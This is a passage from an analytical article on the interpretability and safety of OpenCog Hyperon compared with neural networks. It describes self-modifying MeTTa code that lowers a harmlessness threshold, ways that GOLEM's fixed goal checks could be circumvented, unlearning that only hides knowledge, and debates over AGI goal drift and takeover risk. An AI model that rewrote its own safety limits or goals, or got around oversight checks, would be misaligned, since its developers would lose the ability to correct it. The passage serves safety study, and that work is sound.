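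A single network is rarely this uncertain. Suppose it receives images of a 1 and a 0 and independently gives each a 50% chance of being a 1. The two symbols then match half the time, so the XOR rule gives the wrong answer half the time. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one reading, even if that reading swaps 0 and 1. If PLN took its premises from such a network, it could start with high confidence in a false statement.

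### Would a person notice?

These scores rate the symbols but don't measure how well people use them. Symbols do give people something to check. If a system reports "red light" when there isn't one, someone looking at the street can see the mistake, but if a network outputs only "stop", they have nothing to compare with the scene.

How much this helps depends on how often the error occurs. If the network mislabels every pedestrian, one scene with a pedestrian is enough to reveal it. If it mislabels one in 50, a reviewer needs to check 149 scenes with pedestrians for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. With 21 concepts per scene, that means checking 3,129 symbols.

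A good test of whether symbols help people understand a system would give two groups the same decisions from that system and show the symbols to only one group. It would count how many new decisions each group predicted correctly and how many planted faults it found. Some of those faults should be shortcuts, because if every symbol were correct, the study would reward people for trusting the labels. Asking people whether an explanation is clear would be a poor test, since the familiar words that make it clear can also hide a shortcut.

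### Reading a neural network directly

Researchers can now partly interpret what happens inside a neural network, although many comparisons assume they can't. A network is made of neurons, each of which outputs a number that depends on the input. For years, researchers doubted that individual neurons were worth studying, because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

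Several results from 2026 support a return to analyzing neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. The researchers then used neurons to trace circuits, the groups of connected units that together produce an answer.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

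Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns against relying on the exact percentages, since they depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons were accurate. They gave a judge model a description of a neuron, and the judge distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised parts of a model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

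*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the answer "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

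However, a network can be hard to interpret even when its individual neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token.

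The connections between units are also hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look important but do nothing useful, using a model with just one layer. Two components may have a strong link even though they are never active together, so someone who read the network like a program would find instructions that never run.

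Two leading interpretability teams have given up full understanding as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move to more practical goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards detecting misbehaviour and tracing its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the text they write reveals less.

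### Following, predicting and correcting

The clearest advantage of symbolic systems is that their decisions are easier to trace. An auditor can recalculate PLN's 0.78 from two premises and two overall shares. Tracing a language model's answer takes much more work. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed 320 neurons per layer for each token, even after they had silenced the weak ones. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, or about 36 hours of reading at ten seconds per neuron. A trace of one answer can leave out most of them, but someone has to decide which ones matter.

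This advantage does not extend to symbols that a neural network supplies. A shortcut can make the system even harder to interpret correctly, because the explanation looks complete but contains a false reason.

Rules are also good for predicting new cases. Anyone who knows that the car must stop for pedestrians can predict what it should do on an unfamiliar road, as long as the symbols are right. Descriptions of neurons are a weaker guide, partly because they predict one unit's activity and not what the whole model will do. Even for one unit, 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and its description is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't. In 10,000 passages, the neuron would respond to ten, but the description would wrongly predict a response to about 500 others.

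The hardest cases to predict are often the ones that matter most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. An accurate description of a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not cover those situations. A shortcut creates the same difficulty for symbols, since the car's labels work until the ambulance rule requires it to distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

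A written rule is easier to correct than a network's weights, because a developer can replace one line and see exactly what it now requires. But a developer who finds that an ambulance waits too long at red lights, and changes the rule without checking the symbols, would cause the accident described above. Correcting the symbols requires retraining the network, and the driving experiment shows that this can make the actions slightly worse.

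Researchers can also find and change mechanisms inside neural networks. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user meant harm. The team traced the wrong answers to a single internal feature associated with refusal, and weakening it raised accuracy to 93%. This confirmed that the feature was a cause of the wrong answers, though whether to remove this behaviour is a separate question.

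Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that passes a test after unlearning may therefore still contain that knowledge.

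### Systems with different abilities

A fair comparison of readability needs two systems that do the same job about equally well. The driving experiment comes close, because DeepProbLog and CBM-AUC had nearly the same score for actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, but its concepts scored 39.4, compared with 62.1 for CBM-AUC. Training DeepProbLog with concept labels too raised its concept score to 60.5, which closed most of the gap. On this task, labelled examples did more than strict logic to make the symbols match their intended meanings.

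No study has compared the interpretability of OpenCog and large language models at similar levels of ability. A small AtomSpace may be easy to read mainly because it holds little, just as a one-layer language model is much easier to study than one that writes software. Nobody knows how readable an AtomSpace would be if it supported the abilities of a leading language model. It might need millions of concepts without familiar names, or it might organise its concepts better than a neural network does.

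The comparison is also becoming less clear-cut, because Hyperon's best-known application already relies on a language model for conversation. Reading its AtomSpace doesn't explain what that model contributes, so better methods for reading neural networks would make neurosymbolic systems more interpretable too. A developer could find the neurons that drive a symbol such as `ice` and test whether they also respond to broken steps. This might expose a shortcut before anyone fitted the robot with spiked wheels.

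## Self-modification and the designers' own safety proposals

Hyperon's designers want it to improve its own programs, so it may be running different programs the day after an audit. Even an auditor who understood every Atom and neuron would understand only the version they examined.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Running a MeTTa program can add Atoms to the AtomSpace or remove them. Programs consist of Atoms too, so the same commands work on programs. Suppose the delivery robot's memory holds the rule `(= (min-harmless) 0.85)`, which sets the lowest probability of harmlessness at which the robot may act. Two lines are enough to change it:

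`!(remove-atom &self (= (min-harmless) 0.85))`

`!(add-atom &self (= (min-harmless) 0.75))`

MeTTa runs a line marked with an exclamation mark rather than storing it. PLN still assigns a 0.78 probability that leaving the parcel is harmless, but the robot now leaves it with the neighbour.

A program can use the same commands on its own definition. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* says self-modifying MeTTa programs are straightforward to write. It also describes recording each program's steps in a separate "history" part of the memory, which would help an auditor find what lowered the minimum.

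The order of the two lines matters if other modules are running. A module that looks up the minimum after the first line runs but before the second finds none. If the lines are reversed, it finds two, because `=` in MeTTa means only "can be evaluated as", and a symbol may have several values. At 0.78, one minimum permits the action and the other forbids it.

### What has to be proved again

A proof about a program applies only to the exact code it analyzes. If a developer proves that the robot never acts below 0.85 and the program then modifies itself, the proof doesn't show that the new version obeys the same limit.

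The work a developer must repeat depends on how the change affects the other modules. In Jones's rely-guarantee method, a new version of PLN that still meets the old conditions needs only a new proof for PLN. If both of PLN's conditions change, the developer must compare its new guarantee with what the other seven functions rely on, and its new rely-condition with what those seven guarantee. These are 14 of the 56 comparisons. If one fails, another module may have to change, which leads to more comparisons. A change to the MeTTa interpreter puts every proof in doubt, because they all depend on it running programs correctly.

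Goertzel and colleagues expect Hyperon's core algorithms to stay fixed until the system passes the human level, while its knowledge and rules of thumb evolve, and then expect it to start redesigning itself fairly rapidly. Self-modification may also extend to neural networks. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, the late-2025 whitepaper includes a way to store tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks use, inside the AtomSpace's data structure. If MeTTa programs can rewrite those numbers, findings about what a network's neurons do will go out of date in the same way as proofs.

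Developers can avoid some of this repetition by proving that every permitted change preserves a required property. If the only command that can alter the minimum accepts only higher values, the minimum will never fall below 0.85, however often the system changes it. This is easy for a single number, but it is much harder to describe in advance which changes to PLN's inference control are harmless.

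### Asking for a proof first

The strictest approach requires the system to prove that a change is good before adopting it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design of this kind. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) explains that the machine accepts a change to itself when it can prove that the change increases expected utility, a measure of how well it expects to meet its goals.

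Alexey Potapov thinks a Gödel machine might be easier to build in Hyperon than in any other framework. Nil Geisweiller, who leads the work on PLN, says the hard part is finding the proofs, which probably need long chains of reasoning. A system could learn from its past successes which steps to try, but it must first succeed at least once. He suggests starting with simple changes, such as tuning one setting, and building up a collection of harder proofs. Skills learned on ordinary problems might also carry over, though he says how far "remains to be seen".

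Most existing self-modifying agents do not use proofs. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, change their own source code and use benchmark scores to select among versions. Goertzel told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), that OmegaClaw agents occasionally disabled themselves by breaking their own code. The agents now clone themselves and try each change on the clone first. This should catch a change that stops the agent immediately, but not one that does harm only under unusual conditions that arise later.

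### GOLEM

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, proposed surrounding a self-improving system with parts that supervise its changes. GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, could go around OpenCog or some other AGI. Its intended property is "steadfastness", which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* defines as keeping the initial goals while radically improving general intelligence. The design has eight parts, and some of them never change in its "fixed" version:

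| Part | What it does | In the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Can change |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Can change |
| Predictor | Estimates which futures a program would lead to | Can change |
| Memory Manager | Decides which records to keep | Can change |
| Historical Repository | Stores past events, actions and internal states | Contents change, structure doesn't |
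| Goal Evaluator | Scores how well a possible future meets the goal | Fixed |
| Tester | Checks Predictors against past records | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Runs the search and installs the best programs found | Fixed |

To replace the Operating Program, the Searcher proposes a candidate. The Predictor estimates how likely each possible future is if the system runs that candidate, and the Goal Evaluator scores each future. One simple way to combine their results is

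`score = sum of (probability of each future × its goal score)`

The Metaprogram installs the program with the best result. These invented figures for the delivery robot show how a choice might go:

| Future | Goal score | Probability with current program | Probability with candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered, nobody hurt | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Parcel not delivered, nobody hurt | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
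| Somebody hurt | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The current program scores 0.895 and the candidate 0.96, so GOLEM installs the candidate, which doubles the predicted risk of injury. The developers gave injuries too small a penalty, and GOLEM would keep the current program only if an injury scored below −6.5. The goal has not drifted, and preserving it does not correct the developers' mistake.

The Predictor can change too, so the Tester has to check its replacements. It does this by backtesting, which measures how well a replacement would have forecast events already in the records. The Hyperon version of GOLEM also tests a new program before installing it and can restore the old one if things go wrong, but this cannot undo an injury that has already happened.

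### What the claim of goal preservation assumes

In 2014, Goertzel described his case for GOLEM as "an informal but careful argument", so it is not a proof. Even the fixed version needs several assumptions.

One assumption is that the Predictor works for programs unlike any the system has run before. Backtesting can show that it forecasts the effects of past programs well, but GOLEM is meant to create much more intelligent ones. Small risks also add up. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the goal unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 changes is about 63%.

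The records must also be unbiased. The Tester is fixed, but the Memory Manager, which selects its records, can change. In the case of the 30 forgotten records, ECAN deleted evidence of harm because no module had used it. If this happened in GOLEM, a Predictor that underestimated harm could pass the backtest with an excellent score.

Even if the Goal Evaluator's code is fixed, the meaning of its inputs can change. Suppose it gives a high score to futures in which an action is `harmless`. If another program changes what the system labels `harmless`, the Goal Evaluator will reward different futures even though its code is the same. The rest of the system must also be unable to modify the fixed parts. In an AtomSpace without access rights, two lines of MeTTa could replace one of them.

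Steadfastness requires improvement as well as stable goals. Goertzel acknowledges that it may be hard to prove an OpenCog-based GOLEM would improve at a useful rate. The fixed version looks easier to prove safe, but he sees advantages in an "adaptive" version in which everything can change. The adaptive version could learn more, and it would not permanently constrain an advanced system with rules written by much less advanced ones. The Hyperon paper favours letting the top-level goals change much more slowly than the rest of the system, though it says that how goals would evolve in such a system is "not at all well understood".

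### Goals that recover from damage

Goertzel has worked on goal preservation for many years. Goertzel (2008) began an early paper on the subject by warning that its mathematics proved nothing. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) is about metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. The basic idea is that each deliberate change should bring the system closer to its intended goals.

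A newer proposal, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), extends this to accidental damage. It suggests copying a system into a sandbox, deleting the statement of a goal, and measuring whether the system's memories and habits regenerate it. Goertzel argues that a system needs both the ability to regenerate goals and a check on deliberate changes. The check does not stop goals from fading through forgetting, and a goal that can regrow may still not survive one approved change that is too large.

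A simple model shows how the two work together. Let d be the system's distance from its intended goal, starting at 0. Suppose each change adds 0.1, and repair removes half of the existing distance between changes:

`new d = 0.5 × d + 0.1`

The distance then never exceeds 0.2, even after thousands of changes. If repair removes only 5% of the distance each time, the distance passes 1 at the fourteenth change. A system that loses its goal at a distance of 1 would lose it at that point, although no single change looked serious.

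In Hyperon, the repair process competes for attention with everything else the system does. Goertzel points out that an attacker could weaken a goal indirectly by depriving the repair process of attention. He therefore wants to guarantee that process a minimum share of resources. A proof that goals recover would have to cover this guarantee as well as the repair rules.

A reader of the post raised the more serious objection that the measure shows how far the system has moved from its present goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified correction. If the developers deleted a badly worded goal, the system might restore it. Goertzel had not yet run the planned experiments when he wrote the post.

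### A language model as judge of ethics

Preserving a goal is useful only if the goal describes good behaviour. Goertzel and colleagues would base part of that description on the language model mentioned earlier, which imitates human ethical judgements. PLN would check the model's answers. Hyperon could also have, as one of its top-level goals, choosing actions the model rates as ethical.

They base the proposal on experiments with GPT-4, Llama and other models, which they say predicted the choices of highly ethical people better than most people do. They conclude that knowing what people consider right will not be the hard part. They worry more about deliberate deception and about balancing ethics against practical demands.

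Suppose someone sends the robot a false message that the neighbour has cleared the ice, and the language model rates leaving the parcel as acceptable. PLN could flag a conflict if the AtomSpace held a recent temperature reading and a camera report of ice. It could also query the model again in different words and compare the answers. But PLN has no separate source of moral knowledge. If the model rates something as acceptable that most people would condemn, PLN can detect the error only if it already has premises about what people condemn.

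The two checks may also fail together. If the language model misses 5% of harmful actions and PLN misses 10%, only 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent, but as many as 5% could if both rely on the same false description of the path. PLN may also never consider the camera report if ECAN gives it too little importance. The safety function then depends on interacting modules, so a developer who wants to prove that it works has to analyse the same interactions that make OpenCog hard to check. A separate action check with its own protected log avoids much of this, but it covers only harms that someone has written down.

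Making the judge's approval a goal would also lead MOSES to favour procedures that the judge overrates, just as it favours programs that PLN overrates. If the judge wrongly approved one in every 1,000 harmful procedures, a search through 10,000 of them would find about ten that passed.

### Improving the odds

Goertzel and Joel Pitt took a broader approach in their 2012 paper "Nine ways to bias open-source AGI toward friendliness". They thought a guarantee of friendliness was unlikely to be possible, but that developers could still improve the odds. In shortened form, their nine ways are:

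1. Give the system the ability to learn and combine different kinds of ethical knowledge.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
3. Build stable goal systems arranged in a hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link the system closely to the "global brain", the network of people and computers.
6. Encourage people with very different views to work towards agreement.
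7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The ninth way seems to contradict the fourth, but Goertzel and Pitt argued that the same ideas would develop more slowly on earlier, weaker computers. That argument is much weaker now because computers have become far more powerful since 2012. The third and fourth ways come closest to requirements that a developer could check. For example, a rule might allow one self-modification a day and require a person to approve it. Most of the others depend on how people behave around the system.

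The Hyperon team still takes this general view. Goertzel and colleagues don't expect strong guarantees about AGI, any more than about biotechnology or nanotechnology. They think early systems working in healthcare, education, science and art would become more compassionate through the work. They call this "intuitive" and offer no experiment to support it. Goertzel put the aim of beneficial AGI in the title of his paper for the AGI-25 conference (Reykjavik, August 2025), *OpenCog Hyperon: A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

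Upbringing and goal preservation can conflict. Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj describe stages of ethical development that a person or an AGI might pass through. At the highest stage, which they call reflective, a mind is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs. A GOLEM with a fixed Goal Evaluator could never make such a change in practice, whatever it had learned, while one with an adaptive Goal Evaluator could reason its way to abandoning a good goal as well as a bad one.

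Goertzel and Pitt concluded that the benefits of open code outweighed the risks, because secrecy does not reliably keep code from malicious people and more readers can help with unexpected problems. But anyone with a copy of an open GOLEM can replace its Goal Evaluator. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel hopes that a copy cut off from a large shared network would fall behind the original, but he admits that an attacker might need an advantage in only one field, such as engineered diseases.

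### The dispute over guarantees

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more pessimistic about proceeding without guarantees. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI work. In a 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", Goertzel summarized its position as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a special, provably friendly design will very probably bring about the end of humanity.

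As he reconstructed it, the argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second claim is that human values are complex and fragile, so a system that gets them roughly right may still produce a terrible outcome. The third is that a system that improves itself very quickly may leave people no time to correct it.

Goertzel replied that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random, and that developers would change the odds by choosing an architecture and teaching the system among people. He also doubted that human values were so fragile, since they have changed so much over history. He accepted that the danger was possible but said he had seen no convincing argument that it was likely. He and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, continued the argument in a written dialogue in 2012.

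The reply about random minds is a good one, but the developers still have to show that their architecture and teaching work. Goertzel often compares teaching an AGI to bringing up children. Shapira, who shares many of MIRI's concerns, objects that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agrees that children are born with a capacity for compassion and says that an AGI would need a suitable motivational system as well as a good upbringing. The teaching can therefore work only if the developers have already succeeded in building such a system.

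They also disagree about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Goertzel calls it misleading. He suspects that superintelligent systems may tend towards compassion even if they start out "kind of nasty", but he told Shapira that he had not quite managed to convince himself of this.

The two sides are closer on the possibility of proof than their conclusions suggest. Goertzel says that his work and MIRI's ran into the same obstacle, which is that the mathematics is clearest for systems with almost unlimited computing power and reveals little about systems barely able to think at a human level. He believes he has found ways to keep goals stable, with high probability, once a system is intelligent enough to simulate the effects of changing itself, but he has no such proof for a system near the human level.

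Goertzel says he worries most about the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, which is also where his mathematics is least helpful. A system whose goals drifted during that period could later become very good at preserving the wrong ones.

Goertzel also proposes a weaker goal than the one AGI critics at MIRI usually discuss. In his post on avoiding catastrophe, he argues that an AGI need not share all human values as long as it never destroys or severely harms humanity. That condition is closer to a safety property than a requirement to be compassionate would be. But to prove that an AGI meets it, someone would have to define severe harm precisely and describe how the system's actions could cause it.

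Goertzel regards the lack of a workable formal model of the human world as the main bottleneck. Programs can already help to formalise mathematics and prove theorems, and he thinks AGI designs can be formalised too. He would like researchers to build the best model of the human world they can and use it to study how practical systems change their goals. He also supports Steve Omohundro's proposal to replace the world's computer infrastructure with formally verified software, though he doubts that this would guarantee protection against a rogue AGI.
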